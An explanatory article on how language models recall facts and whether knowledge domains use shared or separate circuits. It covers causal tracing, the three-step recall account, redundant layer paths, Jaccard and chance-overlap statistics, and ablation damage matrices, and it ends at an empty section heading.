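# Shared and separate circuits for different knowledge domains in language models

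## How a language model recalls a fact

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, store many facts in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", "The chemical symbol for gold is" with "Au", and "The Berlin Wall fell in" with "1989". These facts come from different domains of knowledge (geography, chemistry and history). Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models work, have asked whether a model uses the same internal parts for every domain or separate parts for each. The answer matters to anyone who wants to correct or delete knowledge in one domain without changing the others.

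In this literature, a fact has an entity, a relation and an answer. In the first prompt, the entity is France, the relation is "capital of" and the answer is Paris. In the last prompt, the entity is the Berlin Wall and the relation is the year of its fall.

### The parts of a model

A model begins by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 model on which much of this research rests, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. Every token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers: 48 in the largest GPT-2, 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. A layer does not replace the vector at a token's position. It adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

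$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the total at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ comes from the layer's attention and $m$ from its MLP block. The total at the last position, after the last layer, determines the next token.

Attention is the only channel between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and each head computes how much to copy from every earlier position and what to copy. The traffic runs from left to right only. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on one position at a time. It contains several thousand hidden units, the neurons. Neuron $j$ responds to the incoming vector with some strength $n_j$ and adds its own fixed vector $w_j$ in that proportion, so that the block's whole contribution is a sum:

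$$m = \sum_j n_j w_j$$

An attention head or a whole MLP block counts as one component. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to respond to one concept. A separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) finds these directions. A circuit is the small set of units, and the connections between them, that causes some behaviour, such as answering "Paris".

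Researchers find out which units matter by interfering with them. Ablation switches units off, usually by setting their output to zero or to its average, and shows what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it, researchers save activations from a run on one input, write them over the activations in a run on a different input, and observe the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives a simple example. "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in the new context.

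### From a storage site to three steps

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and influential answer to the question of where a model stores facts. The researchers used a form of patching called causal tracing, in which they ran each prompt three times. In the first run, the model read a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and answered "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the entity's tokens, so that the model usually no longer answered correctly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single vector from the first run, at one layer and one position, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

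Over 1,000 statements in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the entity, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors in the last layers near the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, but the early site was a new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contribution there, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts and release them as the model processes the entity's last token, and they conjectured that any block in that range could hold any fact equally well. On this view, facts about France and facts about gold would be stored in the same blocks, and any separation between domains would have to lie within a block.

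The exact numbers may depend on how the prompt was corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared corruption methods and found that the choice can change which parts of a model look important. Some methods may also put the model into states that ordinary text would never produce.

Causal tracing shows where restoring a vector recovers the answer, but not how the answer gets from the entity to the end of the sentence. Geva and colleagues studied this in the largest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and blocked or zeroed one section of the computation at a time. They describe recall as a three-step process.

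The first step is enrichment of the entity. In "The capital of France is", early MLP blocks add information associated with France to the vector at "France", whether or not the prompt needs it. To measure this, Geva and colleagues found the 50 vocabulary items closest to the vector at the entity's last token and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia passages about the entity. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut the share by about 88 per cent, whereas zeroing the attention contributions cut it by less than 30. For "gold", one would expect associations with metals, jewellery and money to accumulate in the same way. The name "Berlin Wall" spans several tokens, so attention first has to bring information from "Berlin" to "Wall" before the model can look up the pair.

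Next, information about the relation reaches the last token. Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to any token outside the entity, over a window of a few layers, and the probability of the answer fell by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the entity had its effect at later layers. So by the time the last position draws on "France" or "gold", it already carries something like "capital" or "chemical symbol".

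In the last step, extraction, attention heads retrieve the answer from the entity's position. Blocking attention to the entity in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP blocks. The heads also select the answer, which just before extraction ranked on average around 1,000th among the vocabulary items closest to the entity's vector. A head picks out "Paris" from the many things associated with France because the last position holds the matching relation.

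Word order complicates the comparison between the three prompts. In the first two, the relation comes before the entity, so the position of "France" can already contain information about "capital". In "The Berlin Wall fell in", the relation comes after the entity, and because tokens cannot attend to later ones, no information from "fell in" can reach "Wall". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this is true of ordinary left-to-right models in general, where enrichment of an entity that comes first depends on the entity and any text before it. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by word order and found that entity information reached the last position in the same range of layers either way. Blocking the relation did hurt predictions more, and over more layers, when the relation came first. They attribute this to the first token's position, because blocking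 the first token in GPT-like models hurts predictions whatever the token is. When they left the first token unblocked, the drop from blocking the entity shrank from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. The order of the steps stayed the same in this check, but blocking the first token had somewhat inflated the main effects.

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the components GPT-2 medium uses to complete "The official language of France is". The method cuts the connections between components one by one and discards those whose loss barely changes the answer. Head 13 in layer 14 draws on the relation and outputs tokens such as "language". Head 7 in the same layer carries information from "France" to the last position, and its output already contains the answer. The MLP block in layer 17 combines the two, after which "French" is the top candidate.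 Yao and colleagues saw the answer rise gradually through the early and middle layers, which fits poorly with the idea that the model extracts the fact in a single late step.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks are important in GPT-type models but found that Qwen-type models rely more on attention to recall facts. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys later work and lists, among other refinements, the finding that several mechanisms promote an answer at once and their effects add up.

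### More than one route to an answer

The three-step account does not specify which early layers perform enrichment. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a given fact needs and found that retrieval is redundant and spread across layers that are not all adjacent.

Their method has two operations. The first, "lock", takes the entity's vector after some layer and feeds it unchanged to all the layers above, at that position. The earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly marks where it has finished processing the entity. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", this is layer 9. The second, "isolate", tests which layers below that point are unnecessary. It passes Merkel's vector through only a few chosen layers, each taking its input from the previous chosen one. The skipped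 layers receive vectors from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", so any information they pass to later positions is wrong for Merkel. If the output is still "German", recalling the fact did not require the skipped layers. The search always tries the longest jump first. For Merkel, a jump straight to layer 5 failed, a jump to layer 4 worked, and the next jump went to layer 8.

Hochman and colleagues ran this search on 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each of two models. They then repeated it without the upper limit on depth to see whether the model had a second, deeper path to the same answer.

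| Average over prompts | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the first path, counting the input embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

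"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA. Two-thirds of LLaMA's first paths skip no layers, and the average skip is 0.7 of a layer, so the LLaMA result is mostly that recalling a fact requires every one of the first five or six layers. Redundancy is the stronger finding, and it holds for both models. In about a third of the prompts (35.4 per cent for LLaMA, 32.8 for Qwen), joining the start of the first path to the end of the second still produces the right answer.

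The study also complicates the account in which enrichment comes first and extraction afterwards. When Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers the finished entity vector but replaced all the earlier vectors with the wrong entity's, LLaMA lost the answer in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56.05 per cent. It seems that later positions often draw on the entity's vector before it is finished.

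Interventions show that the second paths exist, but Hochman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model uses them on undisturbed text or whether they are leftovers of training. The depth of these paths also depends on which vector the skipped layers receive. When those layers received a held copy of Merkel's own vector instead of Gates's, LLaMA's second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, though their length hardly changed. The search is greedy and tries only two depth limits, so it probably misses further paths.

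This redundancy makes it harder to compare domains. Ablating one set of layers may not stop the model from recalling a fact, because it can use another set. If a search finds different circuits for gold and France, the difference may partly reflect which of several working circuits the search happened to find. Hochman and colleagues examined relations separately. Some broad relations, such as the continent a place lies on, needed fewer layers than narrow ones, such as a company's headquarters, but the ranking changed between the two models and between first and second paths. They treat the pattern as anecdotal, which seems right.

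### Three senses of "shared"

Researchers use "shared" to mean that two prompts go through the same sequence of steps, that they use the same components for those steps, or that they use the same neurons or features inside those components. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one kind of sharing for evidence of another.

The evidence for the sequence of steps is good. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) used patching to find when the relation and the entity each take control of the output at the last token. In four model architectures and eight families of prompts, the relation took control in the middle layers and the entity only in the late ones. The inputs included countries and chemical elements, but also verbs to put into another tense and nouns to make plural. Turning "gold" into "Au" thus follows the same sequence as finding a country's attribute or forming a plural. Because the sequence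 is this general, it reveals little about how the model organises chemistry.

Recalling historical facts may involve an additional mechanism, because many historical questions include a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a year in the prompt, such as who held an office. In four models, information about the year traveled along two parallel routes, one through the entity's last token and one directly to the last position, where MLP blocks used it to favor the right answer. The prompt "The Berlin Wall fell in" asks for a year but doesn't include one, so a model can complete it without these routes, but a test of "history" built from other prompts might require them.

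Different facts share only some of a model's components. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) sorted the 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B, an open model, by the tokens and facts they help predict. In the finished model, 233 heads had a general role, contributing across whole sentences, while 78 contributed only to the answers for particular relations and 99 only to the answers for particular facts. Nearly 60 per cent were inactive. The fact-specific group was not very stable. Its membership overlapped by only 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, with that in the latest earlier snapshot examined, although the model did more than two-thirds of its training after that snapshot. All ten relations in the study ask for a place, a language, a sport or a person's name, so the study does not show whether recalling a fact about gold would use the same 233 heads. Geva and colleagues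 found seven heads in GPT-2 that each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts and encoded hundreds of associations. The published examples from three of these heads pair Finland with Finnish, Chicago with Illinois, and Seoul with Korea. A few widely used heads therefore seem to store geography, or at least places and nationalities.

Two prompts can use all the same components but almost entirely different neurons within them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for tasks such as addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice questions. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the Gemma-2 models, under one of the paper's two methods, the index for any two tasks was between 0.62 and 1.00 for circuits of components, but never above 0.12 for circuits of neurons. These are tasks rather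 than domains of knowledge, but the same gap can arise between domains because an MLP block's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, and different neurons can contribute for different prompts.

Geva and colleagues examined the neurons that add most to an entity's vector in GPT-2. They found one in layer 4 that promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer" for Leonard Bernstein, and another in the same layer that promotes "Hockey", "NHL" and "athleticism" for the hockey player Brett Hull. The same block therefore enriches both entities, but through different neurons. In the largest GPT-2, such a block has 6,400 neurons. Suppose that fifty of them contribute most of the enrichment for "France", another fifty for "gold" and a third fifty for "Berlin Wall". All three prompts would pass through enrichment, relation and extraction in that order, and a map of components would show complete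 overlap at this block, while a map of neurons would show none. Zeroing the block could then make the model lose all three answers, "Paris", "Au" and "1989", while zeroing the fifty neurons for gold might make it lose only "Au".

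## How overlap between two circuits is measured

That example assumes that fifty neurons belong to gold and fifty to France. In a real model, researchers first have to find the units for each domain, and their method affects how much the sets overlap. The procedure is much the same for components, neurons and features. Researchers choose prompts for each domain, score every unit, keep the highest-scoring ones, merge the results from many prompts into one set per domain, and compare the sets.

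### From prompts to a set of units

Prompts usually come in pairs. The model completes one correctly, such as "The chemical symbol for gold is", and the other is a near copy with a different answer, such as the same sentence about silver. The aim is to estimate how much each unit contributes to the choice between "Au" and "Ag". Patching units one at a time would take a separate run for each, which is too slow for a model with a million neurons, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching, which scores them all together. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it to compare 46 tasks, among them arithmetic and subject-verb agreement. They score neuron $i$ as

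$$s_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \, g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt and $g_i$ is the gradient, the rate at which the margin between the two answers changes as that activation changes. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the output depends on its response.

The second prompt therefore matters as much as the first. A neuron that responds to "chemical symbol" is about equally active for gold and silver. The difference in its activity is close to zero, and so is its score, however much the model's answer depends on it. If the second prompt asked for the atomic number of gold instead, the same neuron could have one of the highest scores. Two studies of "chemistry" could find different neurons just because they used different second prompts.

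In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) averaged each neuron's activity over all the questions in a domain instead of using pairs. This method can pick up neurons that respond to the whole domain, but a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

The next step is to choose a cut-off for which neurons to keep. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model, and repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 0.05 to 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues kept 2 per cent. Because no single cut-off is correct, a result that holds across a range of them is stronger evidence than a result at one.

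There are two common ways to combine the results from many prompts into one circuit. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the prompts in a task and kept the neurons with the highest totals. A few prompts with very large scores can dominate such a sum. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead selected a set of units for each prompt and kept the units that appeared in at least a fraction $P$ of the sets, where $P$ is called the consensus threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 50 per cent, a neuron must appear in at least 500 sets to be kept.

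Merging circuits by vote can greatly shrink the set. The paper kept the top 10 per cent of units for each prompt and set the vote threshold at 50 per cent. It used two scoring methods, which often select different units for the same task. Under one of them, the merged set covered a median of 88.6 per cent of a single prompt's circuit when the units were components, but only 3.9 per cent when they were neurons. At a threshold of 85 per cent, the neurons' share was practically zero, so two merged sets of neurons could hardly overlap, whatever the model does.

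Both methods also assume that all prompts in a domain use the same mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when they do not by searching for one circuit on a mix of addition problems and prompts that ask which object is in which box. The circuit they found reproduced the model's behaviour on both tasks about as well as the circuits found for each task alone. Of its connections, 28 per cent belonged to both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the box circuit. A "chemistry circuit" found from prompts about symbols, reactions and discoverers could likewise combine several circuits.

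### The Jaccard index and chance overlap

Most studies compare the final sets with the Jaccard index, which some papers call IoU, for "intersection over union":

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the chemistry set and the history set have 100 neurons each and 20 in common. Together they contain 180 different neurons, so their Jaccard index is 20/180, or 0.11. Each set shares 20% of its neurons with the other, so readers who mistake the index for that percentage will underestimate the overlap.

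Sets chosen at random overlap too. If a model has $N$ units and each set holds a fraction $p$ of them, a given unit lands in both sets with probability $p^2$. The expected number of shared units is $p^2N$, and the two sets together contain $2pN - p^2N$. Dividing one by the other gives the chance overlap:

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The same index can therefore mean very different things, depending on how many units the researchers kept:

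| Units kept for each domain | Chance overlap | An index of 0.05 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 100 times chance |
| 2% | 0.010 | 5 times chance |
| 10% | 0.053 | about what chance gives |

Many papers report only the raw overlap, without comparing it with chance. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1 per cent of units by importance for each of mathematics, code and general text. In MLP blocks, the units in all three sets made up 0.085 of the units in at least one set, which the paper describes as "only about 8.5%". Three random sets of that size would give about 0.00003. The measured overlap is about 2,500 times larger, which is strong evidence of sharing, even though most of the selected neurons are not common to all three sets.

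In Han and colleagues' study, tasks from different cognitive domains, such as social and physical reasoning, had an average overlap index of 0.030, which means that two such tasks share only about 6 per cent of their neurons. The paper fairly calls these neurons "largely distinct", but the index is also sixty times the chance value.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, corrected for chance overlap. They looked for units that respond to one of five personality traits and kept the top 10 per cent for each trait. They then divided the Jaccard index for each pair of traits by the value expected of random sets, so 1 means chance-level overlap. Every pair scored far below 1.

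The chance value in the table does not always apply. When a consensus threshold has reduced the sets from 10 per cent of the neurons to 0.5 per cent, chance must be calculated from the final size, which gives 0.0025 instead of 0.053. Chance also depends on where the neurons are in the model. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four of their cognitive domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. If all the selected neurons came from one third of the model, random sets drawn from that third would have an index of 0.0015, so an observed index of 0.030 would be twenty times chance.

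Chance can affect the overlap between sets of components because the sets are small. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10 per cent is 23 of them. Two random sets of 23 share two or three components on average, but sharing none or five would not be unusual, and five would give an index of 0.12.

### Sets of different sizes

The Jaccard index also depends on whether the sets are the same size. Suppose that 20 neurons for chemical symbols all lie inside a set of 200 for chemistry in general. The index is 20/200, or 0.1, slightly lower than in the earlier example, where four-fifths of each set lay outside the other. No overlap could have produced a higher value, because the index can never exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. A second measure, containment, divides the shared units by the size of the smaller set:

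$$C(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Containment, the share of the smaller set's units that are also in the larger set, is 1 when the larger set includes all of the smaller one. Its chance value is the fraction of all units that the larger set holds, so containment in a very large set is unremarkable. Consensus thresholds often leave sets of different sizes, so a low overlap index on its own may only mean that fewer units met the threshold across one domain's prompts.

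Neither the Jaccard index nor containment shows whether one circuit can perform another's task. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of the same task, for example by changing the syntax or the number of people in a sentence, and found a circuit for each. They then ran the model with only one version's circuit intact and tested it on another version. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit could handle the other's version. In 86 pairs only one could, and in 7 neither could. The median Jaccard index was nearly the same for the pairs that worked in one direction (0.55) and in both (0.54). Containment would not have separated these two groups either, because all the circuits contained the same share of the model's connections.

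### How much overlap to expect within one domain

Chance overlap gives the low end of the scale, and overlap between two groups of prompts from the same domain gives the high end. The high end is usually below 1 because two such groups rarely yield identical sets. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, circuits for versions of one task had median indices between 0.45 and 0.55, against a chance value of 0.026. An index of 0.5 between chemistry and history in that setting would therefore not be evidence that the domains are separate.

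A study of domains therefore needs a within-domain baseline, such as the overlap between two groups of chemistry prompts. If chemistry and history overlap at 0.10, the division into domains explains a lot when the two chemistry groups overlap at 0.60, but almost nothing when they overlap at 0.11. Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.129 between tasks in the same cognitive domain and 0.030 between tasks in different domains. To check that this difference was not an accident of the grouping, they shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The real difference was well outside the range that the shuffled labels produced.

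The prompts can also create overlap unrelated to the domain. Seven of Han and colleagues' nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. The examples contain both possible answers, such as "absorbs" and "reflects". A neuron that distinguishes between two labels already in the prompt could score highly in all seven tasks even if it is unrelated to physics. A shared template raises the within-domain baseline and makes domains look more separate than they are.

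Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons merely respond to vocabulary, since social tasks mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents such words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, they found a division between language and everything else, but not between the kinds of reasoning. This suggests that vocabulary alone probably does not explain their result, although GPT-2 is a rough control because it is much weaker than the other models.

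Prompts that call for the same type of answer can also increase the overlap between domains. "Radium was discovered by" and "The Berlin Wall speech was given by" belong to chemistry and history, but both ask for a person, and the model may use the same neurons to produce a name. Multiple-choice tests make this problem worse because every answer is a letter. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues found that the model's representations at the last token grouped by the letter it was about to choose rather than by the question's content. They removed the answer options and recorded activity on the question text alone.

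*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that models use to extract facts from a conversation with those they use to answer questions from stored facts. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the top 30 features for each operation had six in common, a Jaccard index of 0.111. The two operations had no output words in common, so a shared answer vocabulary could not explain the overlap.

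Wording is especially likely to mislead researchers when they pick features by comparing two kinds of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that others would have labelled "reasoning" because they were more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. They then inserted a few words typical of such solutions into unrelated passages. Depending on the model and the data, this activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. In the same way, "chemistry" features found by comparing chemistry with history could respond to words like "compound". A sparse autoencoder may also split one concept into several features, so two domains that share the concept could have different features for it.

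### Scores that push the sets apart

Some ways of scoring units make low overlap almost inevitable. Armstrong and colleagues rank each neuron by its domain share, which is its average activity in one domain divided by the sum of its averages in all the domains:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

Here $M_{d,n}$ is the average activity of neuron $n$ in domain $d$. A neuron's shares add up to one across domains, so a high share in chemistry leaves little for history, and at most one domain can have more than half of the neuron's activity.

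Suppose there are four domains, and one neuron has an activity of 8 in each, so its share is 0.25 in every domain. A second neuron has an activity of 0.5 in chemistry and 0.1 in each of the other domains, so its chemistry share is 0.625. The second neuron is included in the chemistry set, while the first is in no set, even though it is sixteen times as active on chemistry prompts. If the researchers had ranked neurons by activity alone, the first neuron could have been in all four sets and raised the overlap between every pair.

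The published values match this expectation. Armstrong and colleagues compared four broad academic domains (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) in three models. With 2 per cent of neurons in each set, chance overlap is 0.010. Five of the six pairs were at or below 0.0015 in every model. Only biomedicine and elementary science exceeded chance, at 0.0115 to 0.0162. This overlap is more informative than the other values because it appeared despite the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the biology questions in both domains.

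They had also excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest average activity across domains, because switching these off damages performance in every domain. This makes sense in an ablation experiment, but it removes some of the neurons that domains are most likely to share.

The below-chance values in Harada and Hamada's study probably have a similar cause. They ranked units by how well their activity separated statements about one trait from statements about the other four, so a unit that responds to two traits scores poorly. They acknowledge that their method does not look for units shared by several traits. An overlap below chance is therefore a reason to check the scoring method before drawing conclusions about the model.

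### Ablation and the damage matrix

Overlap compares lists of units. To find out what the model needs those units for, researchers ablate each domain's set and test the model on every domain. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each ablated set and a column for each domain tested. Since removing any units does some harm, each entry should be net of a control:

$$D_{A \to B} = \text{loss on } B \text{ without } A\text{'s units} - \text{loss on } B \text{ without random units}$$

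In a perfectly modular model, only the diagonal, where the ablated set and the tested domain match, would differ from zero.

Here is an invented matrix for two sets of 100 neurons that don't overlap. Each entry is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, beyond the loss from 100 random neurons.

| Ablated set | Chemistry questions | History questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry neurons | 40 | 35 |
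| History neurons | 34 | 38 |

The neuron sets for chemistry and history can have a Jaccard index of 0 even if removing chemistry from the model would also remove most of its history. This can happen when the scores reflect preference, because a neuron that is slightly more active for chemistry goes into the chemistry set even though the model may need it just as much for history. Armstrong and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in their academic domains. Their sets had almost no overlap, and the damage spread to other domains, although it was heavier on average in the set's own domain.

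*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* summarises the matrix in one number, specificity, which is the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For chemistry in the table, that is 40 minus 34, or 6 points. The chemistry row gives a different comparison: ablating the chemistry neurons does 40 points of damage to chemistry and 35 to history, a difference of 5. The row is more useful to someone who wants to delete chemistry, because it shows how much the deletion would damage other subjects.

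The difference between diagonal and off-diagonal damage is a safer measure here than their ratio. In their comparison of languages and computer code, Armstrong and colleagues report diagonal damage between 37 and more than 500 times the off-diagonal damage, but the off-diagonal averages are so close to zero that tiny changes in them change the ratio greatly. In the model with the ratio of 37, the off-diagonal average was slightly negative, so ablating another domain's neurons did slightly less harm than ablating random ones.

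The control must be chosen carefully. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* replaces heads only with other heads and MLP blocks only with other MLP blocks, because losing a whole block is usually much worse than losing a head. Mao and colleagues drew their random features from the same layers as the circuit and averaged over five draws. Armstrong and colleagues used a single random set. On 150 mathematics problems, their smallest model scored 36.0 per cent with those neurons switched off, compared with 30.7 per cent intact. They attribute the gap to sampling error, but every net figure for that model on this test includes the gap.

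If researchers ablate a set of neurons and then test the model on the prompts they used to select those neurons, some harm is almost guaranteed. Han and colleagues always tested on a different task, so damage within a domain meant that the neurons mattered beyond the task used to identify them.

A large entry in the matrix shows that the model depends on those units for that domain, at least when nothing takes their place. A small entry is harder to interpret because the model may have a second route to the same fact, as Hochman and colleagues found. Damage to several domains is also ambiguous, because the units may store facts from all of them or do something more general, such as keeping the output grammatical.

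Ablation can damage one task selectively even when its circuit overlaps heavily with another task's circuit. For example, a chemistry circuit and a second circuit, each with 100 neurons, might share 90, but chemistry might depend mostly on the ten neurons found only in its own circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this by dividing each pair of circuits into shared units and units exclusive to each task, then ablating each group separately. If ablating the exclusive units harms only their own task, those units are a possible target for a selective edit, even if the Jaccard index is high.

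## Whether attention heads and MLP blocks form a common bottleneck

Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are the largest units that researchers usually ablate, so sharing between domains should be easiest to find there. If facts from every domain had to pass through one head or a few blocks, those components would form a bottleneck, and removing chemistry from them would also remove history. Ablating a bottleneck specific to knowledge should harm recall in every domain but leave the model able to do things that require no stored facts, such as repeating a name from earlier in the sentence. If those abilities fail too, the component is one that the model needs for everything.

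### Early evidence of reuse

Research on reuse began with tasks and later turned to knowledge. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, 2023) compared circuits for two tasks. The first was indirect object identification, for which other researchers had already mapped a circuit in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model has to supply "Mary". In the second task, the model names the colour of one of several objects in the prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits shared 78 per cent of their attention heads. Although the tasks look different, both require the model to pick one item out of the prompt and copy it.

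Merullo and colleagues note that some heads do very simple jobs, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Models use these heads for many purposes, and the paper contrasts them with components that respond to a single concept or store particular facts. High reuse between two copying tasks therefore does not predict high reuse between chemistry and history. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes from this work that reuse can occur but that researchers should not assume it in a new setting. In its own experiments, heads selected on a symbolic version of a task also affected a version in ordinary language. However, both versions ended in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may only have helped to produce that kind of answer.

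### Six tasks and five models

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani made a broader comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in the prompt, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find the circuit and 200 others to measure the effect of ablation.

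They scored units with two refinements of attribution patching. The gradient at one point can be close to zero even for a unit that matters, so EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs. RelP (relevance patching) instead changes the rules for computing the gradient so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. The results below are for the top 10 per cent of units and a consensus threshold of 50 per cent.

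| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that recurs across the task (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average Jaccard index between two tasks | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |
| Accuracy lost beyond a random ablation, as a share of the intact accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

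Under EAP-IG, a task's component circuit recurs from prompt to prompt and matters to the model's answers, but ablating it harms the task only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit does. For neuron circuits the difference is 29.4 points, although a task's neuron circuit covers very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. The contrast held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with differences of 1.6 points for component circuits and 36.1 for neuron circuits. It shrinks with larger circuits. When they used the top 30 per cent of neurons for each prompt, the difference for neuron circuits fell to 18.1 points.

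Not all six tasks contribute to the contrast. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. On Boolean expressions, the two Gemma models answered only 57 and 64 per cent correctly before ablation, little better than chance, so ablation could not lower their accuracy much.

In Gemma 2 2B, features were about as specific as neurons but much less consistent than components. On average, 17.3 per cent of a prompt's feature circuit recurred across a task, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons and more than 90 per cent for components. Most of the gain over neurons came from the addition task. Specificity, measured as a share of the intact model's accuracy, was 28.3 per cent for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons and about zero for components. Feature circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth of the 2,242 in neuron circuits, which makes them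 easier to inspect.

The feature circuit for indirect object identification also shows a problem with merging many prompts. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts made none of the model's correct answers wrong, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A consensus circuit for chemistry could likewise capture what chemistry prompts have in common but miss the units that supply "Au".

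### Why component circuits overlap

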